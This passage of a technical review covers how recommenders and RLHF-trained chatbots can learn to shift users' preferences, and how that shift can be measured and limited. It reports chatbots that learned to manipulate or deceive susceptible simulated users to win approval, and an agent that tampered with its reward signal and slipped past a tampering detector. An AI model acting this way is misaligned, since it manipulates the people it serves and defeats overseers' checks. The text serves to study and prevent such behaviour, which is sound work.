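- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a in state s, with the person in state θ, leads to s′ and θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person in state θ gives to that step.

The same step can get different scores from different θ. If no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, the model doesn't determine what the learner should do.

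In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original views. The scores are:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the learner adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. With three or more steps, the learner does better by converting him, against his original wishes. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for people who have two possible states and can't change back. If the long-run average score is higher after the change, this objective rewards the change once the horizon is long enough.

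They compared this objective with seven others.

| Who judges each step | Best policy if Bob starts with his original views | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at that moment | convert him, given three steps or more | rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob at the end | convert him, even with only one step | ignores his earlier wishes |
| Bob at the start | leave him alone | locks in his starting views |
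| Bob as he would have become without the system | leave him alone | gives up on improving on that course |
| Bob at that moment, with no effect on his preferences allowed | leave him alone | rules out helpful influence too |
| Bob at that moment, looking only one step ahead | leave him alone | permits quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One version of Bob, chosen in advance | depends on the version | somebody has to choose |
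| Every version of Bob, with none worse off than without the system | leave him alone | often permits nothing at all |

Bob's starting preferences give a good result here only because he starts with his original views. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the learner would earn the most reward by keeping him one, even if he began to have doubts. Starting preferences can also lead a learner to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A learner that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he scores every day of it at −10. Using the preferences he would have had without the system doesn't help, because without it he would have gone on longing to be a poet.

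A rule that no version of the person may end up worse off still allows some influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves prefer either career to staying stuck, so the system may encourage one. But Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the rule permits only inaction in his case. The rule gives every possible self a veto, including selves that only manipulation could produce.

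Carroll and colleagues match these objectives to existing methods, using simplifying assumptions. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks resemble the first row, because users click according to their tastes at the time. RLHF resembles the second row, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. It also resembles the sixth, because training usually rewards the chatbot one reply at a time.

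When scores are added up over time, a learner that trains on star ratings can also gain by changing how people use the scale, even if what they want stays the same. Suppose the original person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the changed person has become a more generous rater and scores them at 25 and 20. Both would rather be left alone. Yet over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Pairwise comparisons remove this particular incentive because they are unaffected by an equal rise in every score.

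### An experiment with simulated users

These examples show what would raise a learner's score, but an actual learner may never find it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for such behaviour by training chatbots on the approval of users simulated by another language model. The chatbots learned to manipulate or deceive the users to win approval. When only a small minority of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise those users and treated the others normally.

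A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. But the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment is evidence of what chatbots can learn, not of how easily real people are swayed. It is also more about gaining people's approval than changing what they want, since a chatbot can get a thumbs-up by deceiving someone whose preferences stay the same.

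### Learning, acquired taste and manipulation

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once energised, she is glad of the nudges and thinks the trainer should give them even when she is too tired to want them. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to what happened to Bob, but a rule that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike. To tell them apart, a developer needs other information, such as how the change came about or what the person thinks of it.

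Franklin and colleagues separate permissible preference change from manipulation. One test they discuss is whether the influence engages a person's capacity for reflective choice. If someone comes to enjoy opera by learning to follow the plots, the change passes this test. It fails if hidden cues caused it, because people can't properly understand a preference if they don't know what caused it. A 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, which they cite, similarly banned subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause harm.

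People also have preferences about their own preferences, which Franklin and colleagues call meta-preferences. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes. People may also care how their preferences change. The smoker might be happy to lose interest in cigarettes by taking up running but object to an app that achieved the same result by frightening them. The dynamic-reward model cannot directly express preferences about how this change happens, because R_θ scores actions, not the change from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to do so.

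Such preferences could distinguish Bob from Diana. If Diana, on a good day, asks the trainer to ignore her when she is tired, the trainer carries out her own plan by nudging her, whereas Bob made no such request. But a system can also influence meta-preferences, so asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change is a weak test, which Bob's conversion would pass. Asking beforehand avoids that problem, but people often can't imagine what they will come to value. Approval both before and after is better evidence than either alone, though requiring both would rule out some good changes that nobody could have foreseen. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

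A deeper objection is that there is no neutral starting preference to protect. Something shaped Bob's original views too, perhaps an earlier recommender, and they have no special status just because he held them when a new system started measuring. Franklin and Ashton point out that one person can have different preferences in different company, which raises the question of which is the true one.

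A common reply appeals to what people would want if they were calm and fully informed and had time to think. Franklin and colleagues answer that this choice of conditions is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true wishes emerge in emotional moments rather than in quiet reflection. A learner also can't work out a person's true preferences from behaviour alone, because it would need added assumptions about what is reasonable to determine both what the person wants and how rationally they pursue it.

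The objection is strong against any method that treats a person's preferences at one moment as final, but it doesn't make all changes equally acceptable. Deceiving someone is objectionable even if their earlier views were an accident of upbringing, and a person can object to how they were changed without claiming that their old taste was right. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single correct objective exists, but they note that people help each other acceptably without one.

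Developers can also remove a reward for changing people without deciding which changes are good. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a learner with no incentive to change preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. The second could gain by keeping people away from good arguments and new evidence, so the first is often preferable. But without the incentive, the learner can still change preferences as a side effect. If the first quiz show gets a 7, the short-sighted learner still recommends it, and the viewer's taste changes.

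## How to tell a change the learner caused from any other change

To find out whether training has changed people, a developer needs to know how the same people would have answered without it. Training records rarely show this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that a set of comparisons usually includes the messages, the replies and the picks, often the dates, and sometimes the raters' identities. The records usually omit what each rater had seen before and how long they had been working. Lambert's open questions about preference data include how repetitive labelling affects raters' own preferences.

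### Why the log is not enough

Suppose raters pick style A over style B a little more often each week. They all started on the same day, and the developer updates the chatbot every Monday. In week four, every rater is judging the fourth version, has had three weeks of exposure to the chatbot and has lived through the same month of news. The new replies, the raters' exposure, outside events or any mixture of these could explain the rise equally well. Collecting more answers in the same way would not help, because version, exposure and date would still change together.

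Here the effect of exposure is not what statisticians call identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the kind collected would not determine its value. Recommenders have a further problem because they use earlier clicks to choose what to show, so the users most exposed to thrillers are mostly people who already liked them.

### Two users with the same estimates

Waggoner proves a related result about the cursor that Madduri's participants steered with their forearm muscles. To follow how the users adapted, the researchers fitted a simple rule to each stretch of data during which the decoder stayed fixed. Let x be what the user sees, such as the distance to the target, and u the muscle signal. The fitted rule is the number E that makes

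Σ (u − E·x)²

as small as possible. (With many electrodes, E is a table of numbers, but the problem is the same.) Waggoner's theorem says that users who adapt in different ways can produce the same series of estimates.

The proof constructs two such users. User A never changes and always responds with u = E\*·x, where E\* is a fixed number. User B responds with u = (E\* + Δ)·x, where Δ varies from moment to moment in such a way that, over each stretch,

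Σ u·x = E\* · Σ x²

The best-fitting E is Σ u·x divided by Σ x², so it equals E\* for both users. For example, suppose x is 1 at four successive moments.

| | Responses in each stretch | Fitted E |
|---|---|---|
| User A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| User B | 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 | 1 |

User B might respond too weakly after every decoder update and then relearn until the next one. The estimates would show no adaptation, even though this user adapts constantly.

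An analyst who looked at the raw responses in order could tell these two users apart if the signals were not too noisy. But even the raw responses are not enough if two things the user sees always change together. For example, if the target's distance and speed rise and fall together, a user who reacts to distance and one who reacts to speed can leave identical records.

The fitted rule can also change when the user has not adapted. Suppose a user's response is always the square root of the cursor's error. Early in a trial the cursor misses by 4, the user responds with 2, and the fitted E is 0.5. Later, after the decoder has improved, the cursor misses by 1, the user responds with 1, and the fitted E is 1. The estimate has doubled although the user still follows the same rule. Waggoner accepts that changing the decoder changed how user and decoder behaved together, but does not accept that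 the estimates show how the user alone adapted.

Waggoner suggests three remedies but does not test them. Researchers could add small random changes, or probes, to the decoder. The probes would not depend on the user's actions, so they would sometimes cause large misses late in a trial and small ones early on. The square-root user would respond to a miss of 4 with 2 both early and late, and the analyst would see that the user had not changed.

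Another remedy is to assume a model of how the user adapts, such as the state-space model of the exoskeleton wearer with constant retention and correction. Far fewer explanations then fit the data, but the conclusion depends on how accurate the assumed model is. Longer runs with fewer resets could also help. Madduri's participants faced a new random decoder every five minutes, so each trial mixed quick adjustment to that decoder with slower learning that carried over to the next trial. In a longer run, the quick adjustment would have time to finish.

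### Designs for a rating pipeline

The simplest safeguard is a set of fixed items, pairs of replies that the developer never changes and mixes into the raters' work every few weeks. If raters' choices between them shift, the replies cannot be the reason. The developer has to pay for these answers even though they add little to training. The gaps between repeats also need to be long, because raters may remember their earlier choices. Few developers seem to publish such data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used preference datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice, and suggest that even a small set of repeats would be informative.

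Raters also change their picks for no visible reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged the same pairs of replies in two sessions and preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were consistent 74% of the time when they had first called one reply much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Raters answer some questions more consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two replies were and later saw the same pairs in reverse order. In 24 repeats, their scores for overall similarity changed by an average of a third of a point on a five-point scale.

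If as many raters switch from A to B as from B to A, A's share stays the same, so the switching isn't drift. The developer should therefore look for a net change in A's share, and expect many individual switches even when there is no drift.

A net change on fixed items could still come from practice at rating, new instructions or the news. A holdout group can rule these out. The developer picks some raters at random to keep working with a frozen model, which no longer updates, and gives them the same instructions and fixed items as the other raters. Influences that affect both groups equally cancel out when the groups are compared. However, the holdout raters compare an old chatbot's replies, and those comparisons are of limited use for training the new one. If the holdout consists of ordinary users, they have to use an outdated product. Large platforms still keep a group of users out of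 all their experiments to measure the combined long-term effect, as Collis describes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*.

A holdout group cannot show whether the raters changed because the chatbot learned from them or simply because it improved. A third group could help if it used a chatbot that improves at the same pace but trains on other people's answers.

The developer can also have newly recruited and experienced raters judge the same replies on the same day, so that the main difference between the groups is past exposure. Google's advertising researchers used this idea on search users, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. One group saw a changed selection of ads for months, while each day a fresh random sample from a large pool saw the same selection for that day only. The difference in how often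 the two groups clicked showed the effect of the longer exposure. People's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. After finding strong effects on phones, Google cut the number of ads there by about half over two years.

This design uses up people quickly, because nobody stays new for long. Later recruits may also differ from earlier ones, so it is better to recruit everyone at once and assign their starting dates at random. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, compared staggered starts with following two groups over time. They simulated a 14-day experiment in which an effect faded at a rate of 0.333. Following two groups gave an average estimate of 0.339 (standard error 0.052). Staggered starts split the same people into many small groups and gave an almost useless estimate of 0.581 (standard error 2.107). But with the two-group method, a seasonal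 change in the effect can look like learning. Staggered starts avoid this by comparing people on the same day.

Randomizing what people see helps separate the effect of exposure from people's tendency to seek out, or be shown, what they already like. A developer can assign whole feeds at random, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X, or let a lottery choose a small share of the items each person sees. The lottery is the recommender's equivalent of Waggoner's probes. Users get some worse recommendations as a result, and they may not cooperate. In the experiment on X, about 85% of participants reported mostly or always using their assigned feed. The researchers compared people by assigned feed, regardless of which feed they actually used. This keeps the comparison fair but tends to understate the effect of using the feed.

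In a washout period, everyone goes back to the same frozen model for a while and then judges the fixed items again. Hohnhold and colleagues at Google similarly gave both groups identical ads after the experiment, so any remaining difference had to come from earlier exposure. A washout rules out passing reactions, such as marking a reply down because this morning's chatbot was better. The method is slow. Google's treatments usually lasted about three months, and the results came only afterwards. A washout can also miss a preference that was real but faded before the second judgment.

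### A gap of 12 points

This invented example combines fixed items with a holdout group. The developer randomly assigns raters to work with either the adapting chatbot or a frozen one. Both groups judge the same fixed pairs before they start and again six weeks later, with 400 answers in each cell of the table.

| Raters working with | Picks of style A before | Picks of style A after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
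| the adapting model | 52% | 70% | 18 points |
| the frozen model | 52% | 58% | 6 points |

The holdout group's 6 points estimate what would have happened anyway through practice, new instructions and outside events. Subtracting them gives

(70 − 52) − (58 − 52) = 12

so the developer attributes 12 points to the adapting model. This is called a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that the first group would also have moved by 6 points if it had worked with the frozen model, which random assignment makes reasonable.

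Each percentage has some sampling error. If the answers are independent, a share p based on 400 answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/400, and the variances of the four cells add up. The standard error of the estimate is

√[(0.52 × 0.48 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.52 × 0.48 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 400] ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 points, so the effect is probably real but the developer hardly knows its size.

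Answers from the same rater are not independent, though. Suppose 20 raters gave 20 answers each, and the correlation between two answers from the same rater is 0.1. The standard correction, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to groups of raters who share working conditions, multiplies the variance by

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The 400 answers then give only as much information as about 138 independent ones. The standard error rises to 8.3 points, and the interval runs from −4 to 28. Testing the same people before and after recovers some precision, because a rater's steady preference for A cancels out when you subtract their first result from their second. Recruiting more raters helps more than asking the same ones more questions.

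### What the 12 points contain

Even a precise estimate would not show what had changed in the raters. They may have become better at spotting faults that style B tends to hide, got into the habit of picking A, or come to like A more.

An experiment at Microsoft shows that a well-measured change can mislead. On its news page, Microsoft replaced a button that led to the Outlook website with one that opened the mail program. Clicks rose by 28%, which looked like success, but the increase shrank day by day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people kept clicking because they expected the old website, and stopped once they learned that the button had changed. Microsoft ended the experiment early to spare its users. Random assignment established that the new button caused the extra clicks, but it could not show that anyone liked the button.

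Two extra measures would help interpret the 12 points. To test for skill, the developer can add pairs in which one reply contains a planted error, with the errors split equally between the styles. If the adapting group catches more of these errors than the holdout group, it has gained skill.

The developer can separate a rating habit from a taste by asking each rater which style their own assistant should use for the next month, then setting it up that way. Both groups should answer before and after the six weeks. If the adapting group also moves towards A for its own use, but hasn't become better at catching errors, a change in taste is the best explanation. If it moves towards A only when rating, it has probably picked up a habit. If it catches more errors and also chooses A for itself, the raters may want the same accuracy as before and have learned that A provides it. The developer can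 test that by giving the holdout raters the same information and asking them again.

It is better to ask raters the question about their own assistant away from the rating page, because people can carry a way of answering from one task to another. Each rater also answers it only once. With 20 raters in each group, the standard error of a simple comparison between them would be about 16 points, so the developer would need hundreds of people.

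### Correcting for what people saw

Experiments are expensive, and developers already have large logs of ratings and clicks. A common way to correct these logs is inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the chance that an answer enters the data. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to recommenders, starting with an imagined audience in which some people love horror films and hate romances, and others the reverse.

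Suppose 50 horror fans would give a certain horror film 5 stars and 50 romance fans would give it 1 star, so the true average is 3. Half of the horror fans rate the film but only a tenth of the romance fans do. The log then contains 25 ratings of 5 and 5 ratings of 1, with an average of 4.3. The correction divides each rating by its propensity and the total by the number of people:

(25 × 5/0.5 + 5 × 1/0.1) / 100 = 3

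Each romance fan who rated the film stands in for ten, and each horror fan for two.

Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on film ratings, where they knew every true rating but revealed only about 5% of them. One set of predictions mistook some 1-star films for 5-star films, and another mistook the same number of 4-star films for 5-star films. The second set had the smaller average error, 0.026 stars against 0.102. But the ordinary average over the revealed ratings made the first set look better, because users seldom rated films they disliked. The weighted averages matched the true errors.

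In that test, the researchers knew the propensities because they had set them. With an ordinary log, developers have to estimate them, which *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) calls a major challenge. Weighted averages also become noisy when some propensities are small. If 8 romance fans instead of 5 had happened to rate the film, the weighted average would be 3.3.

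The method also treats each person's rating of each film as a fixed number waiting to be revealed. Suppose months of horror recommendations have warmed the romance fans to the genre, and they would now give the film 3 stars. With the same propensities, the weighted average is

(25 × 5/0.5 + 5 × 3/0.1) / 100 = 4

This is correct for the current audience, but you can't tell from the calculation that the average used to be 3 or that the recommender raised it. Weighting corrects for which items people saw and rated, but it doesn't correct for how seeing those items changed people.

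An analyst could instead try to weight whole histories, comparing people who saw mostly horror with people who did not. But any particular history is very unlikely. If a lottery chose between two genres 20 times, each sequence would have about a one-in-a-million chance, so almost nobody would have the same history as anyone else.

### When the comparison group isn't clean

Holdout raters may pick up the other group's standards by talking to its raters, sharing a chat channel with them or attending the same training sessions. The estimate will then be too small. If 3 of the holdout group's 6 points came from such contact, the adapting model's effect would be 15 points, not 12. Assigning whole offices or vendors to one version reduces the contact but leaves fewer independent units to compare. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that online, a user with two browsers or devices can also end up in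 both groups.

People also drop out, and those who stay may be the ones who like the system. Suppose everyone in the holdout group answers the retest, but 10% of the adapting group has left, so the 70% describes only those who remain. If everyone who left would have picked B, the share of the whole adapting group picking A is 63%. If they would all have picked A, it is 73%. The estimated difference is 12 points, but the true difference could be anywhere from 5 to 15, before accounting for sampling error.

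In the experiment on X, 22.7% of people who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who kept theirs, and Gauthier and colleagues found that this difference did not explain their results. In some products, users leaving is part of a change's effect. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) proposes jointly estimating how a change affects users' behaviour and how long they stay.

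Once a system is in use everywhere, there may be nobody left to form an untouched group. On X, 76% of the participants already used the algorithmic feed when the experiment began, and moving them to the chronological feed did not return them to their earlier state. Chatbot developers face the same problem, because a rater in the holdout group may use the newest chatbot at home, and a new recruit may have used chatbots for years. The 52% at the start of the invented example would already include the effects of that use. The comparison would still measure the effect of six more weeks with the adapting model, but not the effects of earlier chatbot use.

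Developers can prepare to tell these changes apart by collecting answers to fixed items before a release, or by releasing the system in different regions on random dates, so that the later regions serve as a comparison until they receive it. If nobody did either in time, developers can only assume more about how people change.

*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives assumptions that are enough to estimate a platform's effect without an experiment. In its model, what people watch this week depends on what they watched last week, what the platform recommended last week, and outside shocks such as a news event. This week's recommendations depend on this week's viewing and last week's recommendations.

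An auditor generally cannot identify the platform's effect on people after only one shock. If the platform follows a fixed rule, people with the same recent viewing get the same recommendations, so the auditor has no differences in recommendations to compare. Shocks in two successive weeks are enough. Two people who watch the same things this week can then get different recommendations, because different shocks hit them last week and the platform carries over part of its earlier choice. If all the relationships are linear, a longer record of each person can take the place of the second shock.

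The auditor has to assume that the platform responds to changes in viewing, and that only the most recent week matters, apart from habits the auditor has recorded. The second assumption makes people comparable. Cheng and colleagues show this with American data on avocado prices and sales. When they adjusted for sales in one past period, they could always find comparable periods with high and with low prices. When they adjusted for nine past periods, about a quarter of the cases had no comparable period with a high price. But if older history matters and the auditor leaves it out, the estimate may be wrong. Even a correct estimate would be about what people watch, which can change without any change in taste.

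Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to estimate users' preferences themselves. They train a model on users' past choices to predict how preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has yet deployed. They compare this with how preferences would change under random recommendations, which approximates having no recommender. With simulated users, the predictions were almost as good as if the researchers had known exactly how preferences change.

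In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, even random recommendations changed users' interests, so they can't stand in for having no recommendations. The method also needs a formula that links preferences to choices. If that formula counts every skipped song as disliked, the results will wrongly show a change of taste when listeners start skipping songs they enjoy to steer the system, as many of the music player's users seem to have done.

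## How training can limit the learner's influence on preferences

A developer who can predict how a learner will change people can also train it to change them less. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed doing this for recommenders by penalizing predicted changes during training. Other methods don't measure the changes but restructure training so that the learner gets less reward, or none, for changing people.

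### Penalising a predicted shift

The penalty method starts from a log of what each user saw and picked.

1. The developer trains a neural network to read a user's history and estimate their current preferences. A fixed formula turns the estimate into a probability for each item on offer, and training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit the picks in the log.
2. The developer tries out the new recommender on simulated users. It offers a feed, the network predicts a pick, and both join the history from which the network estimates the user's next preferences.
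3. The developer works out two baselines for the same user. In one, preferences stay where they began. In the other, they move as they would under random recommendations.
4. The developer scores the user's picks by the preferences that the new recommender has produced (R), by the initial preferences (R₀) and by the random-feed preferences (Rₙ).

Training then maximises

R − ν₁(R − R₀) − ν₂(R − Rₙ)

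where ν₁ and ν₂ set how heavily each gap counts. Carroll and colleagues gave the three scores equal weight, which amounts to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. The objective is then the average of R, R₀ and Rₙ, so the recommender does best by showing things that all three versions of the user would like.

The penalty does not measure how far preferences have moved. If a user's taste changed completely but the recommender kept serving what they used to like, R₀ would be higher than R and the penalty would become a bonus.

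Some users have already spent years with other recommenders, so their present preferences are a poor guide to their initial ones. For these users, the researchers train a second network to infer the initial preferences from later choices. It recovers only the preferences and not the rest of the person's state of mind, so some information is lost.

### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because nobody can directly observe a real person's true preferences. They represented each preference and each item as a direction on a circle. A user's choice was worth 1 if the item's direction matched the user's preference and −1 if the two were opposite. Users started with preferences near 130 degrees and gradually adopted ones that they expected their feed to satisfy.

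The researchers gave the recommender an incentive to shift users' preferences towards 270 degrees. Users near that point chose more decisively, so they more reliably picked items they liked and their scores were higher. Under random recommendations, users' preferences drifted the other way, towards 80 degrees.

In the first test, the researchers trained and scored the recommenders using the exact rules by which users changed. They compared short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders, with and without the penalty.

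| Recommender | Score by the preferences it produced | Score by initial preferences | Score by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender moved users towards 270 degrees, where they liked recommendations that had almost no value by their initial preferences. The penalty kept them much closer to where they began. But the last two columns are weak evidence that users were better off, because the penalised recommenders were trained on those scores.

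One objection to the penalty is that it lowers measured satisfaction. The paper calls the loss slight, but the far-sighted recommender's score fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. One reply is that the extra satisfaction existed only when judged by tastes the recommender had produced. Another is that the loss is only 8% compared with the short-sighted recommender, which is closer to common practice and scored 5.71 without a penalty. Neither reply would help a company whose revenue depends on measured satisfaction.

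### When the model of people is wrong

Developers don't know the exact rules by which real users change, so in a second test the researchers trained far-sighted recommenders on the fitted network instead. They then compared the network's estimates of the three scores with the true values.

| Far-sighted recommender | Network's estimate of the three scores combined | True value |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 7.17 | 3.36 |
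| With penalty | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The network ranked the two correctly, but it rated the unpenalised recommender more than twice as good as it was. This is probably because the simulated log contained few users who had seen one kind of content for long. Half of the logged runs switched to a random kind of feed at every step, and most of the rest showed an even mix. The network therefore had little data on users whom a recommender had pushed steadily in one direction, the case a developer most needs to recognise.

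Developers can partly check such a model by testing whether it predicts new picks. When the researchers deliberately gave the network a wrong formula for how users choose, its predictions got worse, which would alert a developer. But different preferences can lead to the same picks, so good predictions don't prove the estimated preferences are right.

The choice of baseline is also open to objection, because the penalty treats the users' drift towards 80 degrees under random recommendations as safe. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use as a baseline a person who knew about everything on offer and could choose freely. They average over several baselines because they don't fully trust any of them. They also point out that ordinary training already includes a choice about this, since it sets the penalty for changing people at zero.

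### Removing the reward that flows through the person

The penalised objective still gives a third of its weight to the preferences that the recommender has produced, so changing people can still pay. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove that part of the reward altogether. They start from a diagram in which each arrow means "affects":

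recommendation → click → reward

recommendation → later preferences → later clicks → reward

When calculating the reward, the developer leaves out the recommendation's effect on the person's later preferences. The recommendation may still change the person, but during training the learner receives only the reward it would have earned if the person's preferences had developed as they would under some default behaviour.

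The television viewer rates dramas 6 and quiz shows 5, but the rating for quiz shows rises to 9 after the viewer watches one. If the default holds the viewer's taste fixed, training gives two quiz shows a total of 5 + 5 = 10 and two dramas 6 + 6 = 12. The learner therefore recommends dramas, even though the viewer's ratings for two quiz shows would have totaled 5 + 9 = 14. Short-sighted training gives the same result here, but a path-specific learner can still plan ahead in other ways, such as giving good service today so that the viewer comes back tomorrow.

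Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting the default by simulating how preferences would develop under a trusted recommender, applying a rule for how they usually drift, or holding them at their present value. The default must not depend on the action the learner is choosing, because the learner's reward would then again depend on how that action changes preferences. If this condition is met, a badly chosen default may lead to poor recommendations, but it doesn't reward the learner for changing anyone's preferences. The penalty method may reward such changes when its model is wrong.

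A path-specific learner can still respond to changes it did not seek. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific learner takes the long way unless the person has already fallen in. Similarly, it would recommend quiz shows to a viewer who had come to like them through friends.

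The same flexibility lets the learner benefit from influencing the person by accident. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then took the short way, and its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. Recommenders also act at random sometimes, so one trained this way could accidentally change a user's taste and then cater to the new one.

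The researchers tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, in which population-based training had made readers' interests change faster. They protected readers' interests but not their loyalty to the site, reasoning that a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. In 100 runs, all three defaults slowed the change in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. Moving learners between environments slowed the change at first but led to more of it by the end.

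The simulated readers' interests still changed, because they grew more interested in whatever they saw and an accurate recommender kept showing them the same topics. Even random recommendations had some effect. The method therefore protects people only if a learner that isn't trying to change them is unlikely to do harm, a condition the researchers call stability. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives being dropped. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already withstand influence from many directions. But they also consider a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising. Removing the learner's incentive to change people would do little for that user. In the experiment on X, an algorithmic feed moved people's political positions within seven weeks, which also suggests that stability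 has limits.

Experiments also cannot measure the path-specific reward over more than one step. Measuring it would require a viewer who had watched quiz shows all month but whose taste had developed as if they had watched dramas. Developers have to simulate that viewer, so they again need a model of how people change, though errors in that model do less damage here.

Someone must also decide which parts of a person to protect from the learner's influence. Loyalty to a news site seems harmless, but with the friendly chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' study, the change that caused concern was that users wanted to come back.

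### Rating one action and taking another

A reply can influence the rating it receives. Suppose a helpful reply deserves 5 points and a flattering one 3, but a user who has just been flattered adds 4 points to whatever they rate next. If users rate each reply after reading it, the flattering reply gets 3 + 4 = 7 points and outscores the helpful one.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) remove this link in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses the rating only to make the rated action more or less likely. If the chatbot flatters users half the time, half of the ratings for each kind of reply include the extra 4 points. Helpful replies average 5 + 2 = 7 and flattering ones 3 + 2 = 5. The 2-point gap is the same as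 it would be without any flattery.

The researchers prove that the average training step is unaffected by such distortion if

recorded rating = true approval of the rated action + c

where c may depend on the situation the learner has created but not on which action the supervisor is rating. Pairwise comparisons have a similar advantage.

Their experiment took place in a simulated 3D world, where an agent collected apples for points. The world stored each rating as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded rating was ever more than 10 points from the true one. The approval came from a program that knew which actions were good.

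| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing far-sighted reward with approval of single steps, which gave the agent no reason to seek out the blocks. It still tampered when it met them on its way to the apples. Separating the two actions reduced this tampering to the level of an agent with nothing to gain from it. With another learning algorithm, the separation reduced tampering from 26% of episodes to 12%.

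Any method that penalises influence with a learned model could fail as the detector did. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a different agent, but during training the new agent learned to nudge the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered unnoticed in 46% of episodes. A recommender could similarly learn to exploit errors in a model of its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues' results show no sign of this, since their penalised recommender's true score was slightly higher than the estimate, but they tested it in only one small simulation.

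Decoupling does not help when influence favours one particular action. Suppose dramas always get 6, while quiz shows get 5 from viewers who have just watched a drama and 9 from those who have just watched a quiz show. If the service shows quiz shows a share p of the time and asks about a separately chosen programme, quiz shows average

5 + 4p

Quiz shows get higher ratings than dramas when p is above a quarter. Training then makes quiz shows more common, which raises their ratings further. When p is below a quarter, training makes them rarer. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that their method could still work if actions that raise their own ratings are rare enough at each step, but they leave the proof to later work.

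The method can therefore correct for a user who starts rating everything more generously, but not for one who develops a taste that is easy to satisfy. It also relies on approval being accurate, so it does not protect against replies that mislead the person rating them. People may also find it harder to rate an action that nobody carried out, because they have to imagine its consequences.

### Setting a limit

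A penalty can always be outweighed by enough engagement. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose fixed limits instead. Let Δₜ be the distance at time t between people's average preferences under the system and their average preferences under a baseline policy. A policy is acceptable only if

Δₜ ≤ δ at every step, and Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

The number δ limits the gap at any one moment, and B limits the total gap over the whole period. Kanwal and Tran have not tested the proposal, and they leave open the values of δ and B, how to measure distance, and which baseline to use.

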